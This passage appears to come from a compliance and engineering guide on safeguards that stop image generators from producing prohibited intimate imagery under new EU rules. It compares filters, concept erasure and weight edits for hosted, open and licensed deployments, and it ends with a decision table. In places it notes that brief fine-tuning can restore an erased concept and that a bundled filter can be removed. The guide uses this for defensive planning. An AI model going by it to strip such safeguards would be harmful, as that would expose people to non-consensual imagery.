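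For open models, a provider's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Neither the article nor the recital says whether a few minutes of further training would count. If it does, the provider is not responsible under this rule for images that users can get only through such training. If it doesn't, an erasure that such training can undo may be inadequate by itself. Removing a filter that came with the model is a much smaller change, so relying on a removable filter seems legally riskier for the provider. The recital does allow for the difference between hosted services and open releases in correcting misuse, since a provider can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

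The prohibition is also narrower than some companies' own rules. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts aren't visible, so it wouldn't apply to many of the bikini edits that X banned, although other laws may.

### A business that runs someone else's model

Many businesses use an image generator that they neither train nor publish. Suppose a clothing retailer licenses a FLUX.2 model and runs it on its own servers so that customers can see themselves in different clothes. The retailer controls every request, as any host does, but it didn't choose the training data or the fine-tuning. Unless it trains the model itself, it has to accept the developer's built-in safeguards and any damage they do to harmless pictures.

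The retailer can add filters, and the license may require them. More simply, it can also limit what customers can ask for. If they can only upload a photograph and choose an item from the catalog, they can't type an adversarial prompt. The retailer would still need to check the finished pictures and the uploaded photographs, for example for children when the chosen item is swimwear.

A restriction like this also reduces wrongful refusals. A general filter for bare skin would reject many of the swimwear pictures the retailer needs. A filter for this product could accept swimwear and reject visible intimate parts, and the retailer could set its threshold with a few thousand pictures from its own catalog.

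Under the new EU rules, a business that merely uses a system breaks the prohibition only if it does so to make the prohibited material. But a business that offers customers an image tool under its own name may count as a provider and need its own adequate safeguards. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises companies to review their acceptable-use rules and the safeguards in their products, particularly for tools that can make or alter realistic pictures.

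### Decision table

The table applies these considerations to the three cases. The first row is a reasonable starting point, but a developer should change it if another choice does better in tests of the complete system.

| | Hosted service | Open release | Business running a licensed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Filters on prompts and finished pictures. Add a correction module or a weight edit if it prevents violations that the filters miss. | Filtered training data and changes to the weights before the first release, with filters supplied alongside. | The developer's built-in safeguards, the business's own filters, and limits on what users can request. |
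| **Persistence** | Users can't remove anything, so this need not affect the choice. | Essential. Keep the unedited version private and measure how much further training it takes to restore the concept. | Users can't remove anything, but the business must make sure that software updates don't switch the filters off. |
| **Updating** | Changes to filters reach every user at once. A weight edit requires new tests of the generator. | A new version doesn't replace the copies people already have, so testing before release matters most. | The business can update its filters at any time but usually depends on the developer for a better generator. |
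| **Computation** | Filters add work to every request, and a correction module adds work at every denoising step. | Users bear the cost. UCE adds no time per picture, and BLOCK added 0.17–0.60 seconds in its developers' tests. | The business bears the cost. Limiting requests is cheap and may make a large filter unnecessary. |
| **Spillover** | Measure wrongful refusals for filters and changes to harmless pictures for modules. The host can reverse either. | Test concepts close to the erased one, because every user receives the damage and can't easily repair it. | Test the requests that matter to the product, such as swimwear for a clothing retailer. |
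| **Auditability** | The host can record every decision, but outsiders can check only what it lets them see. | Anyone can test the weights, but nobody can observe how all the copies are used. | The business can record its filters' decisions and show the licensor that they are running. |
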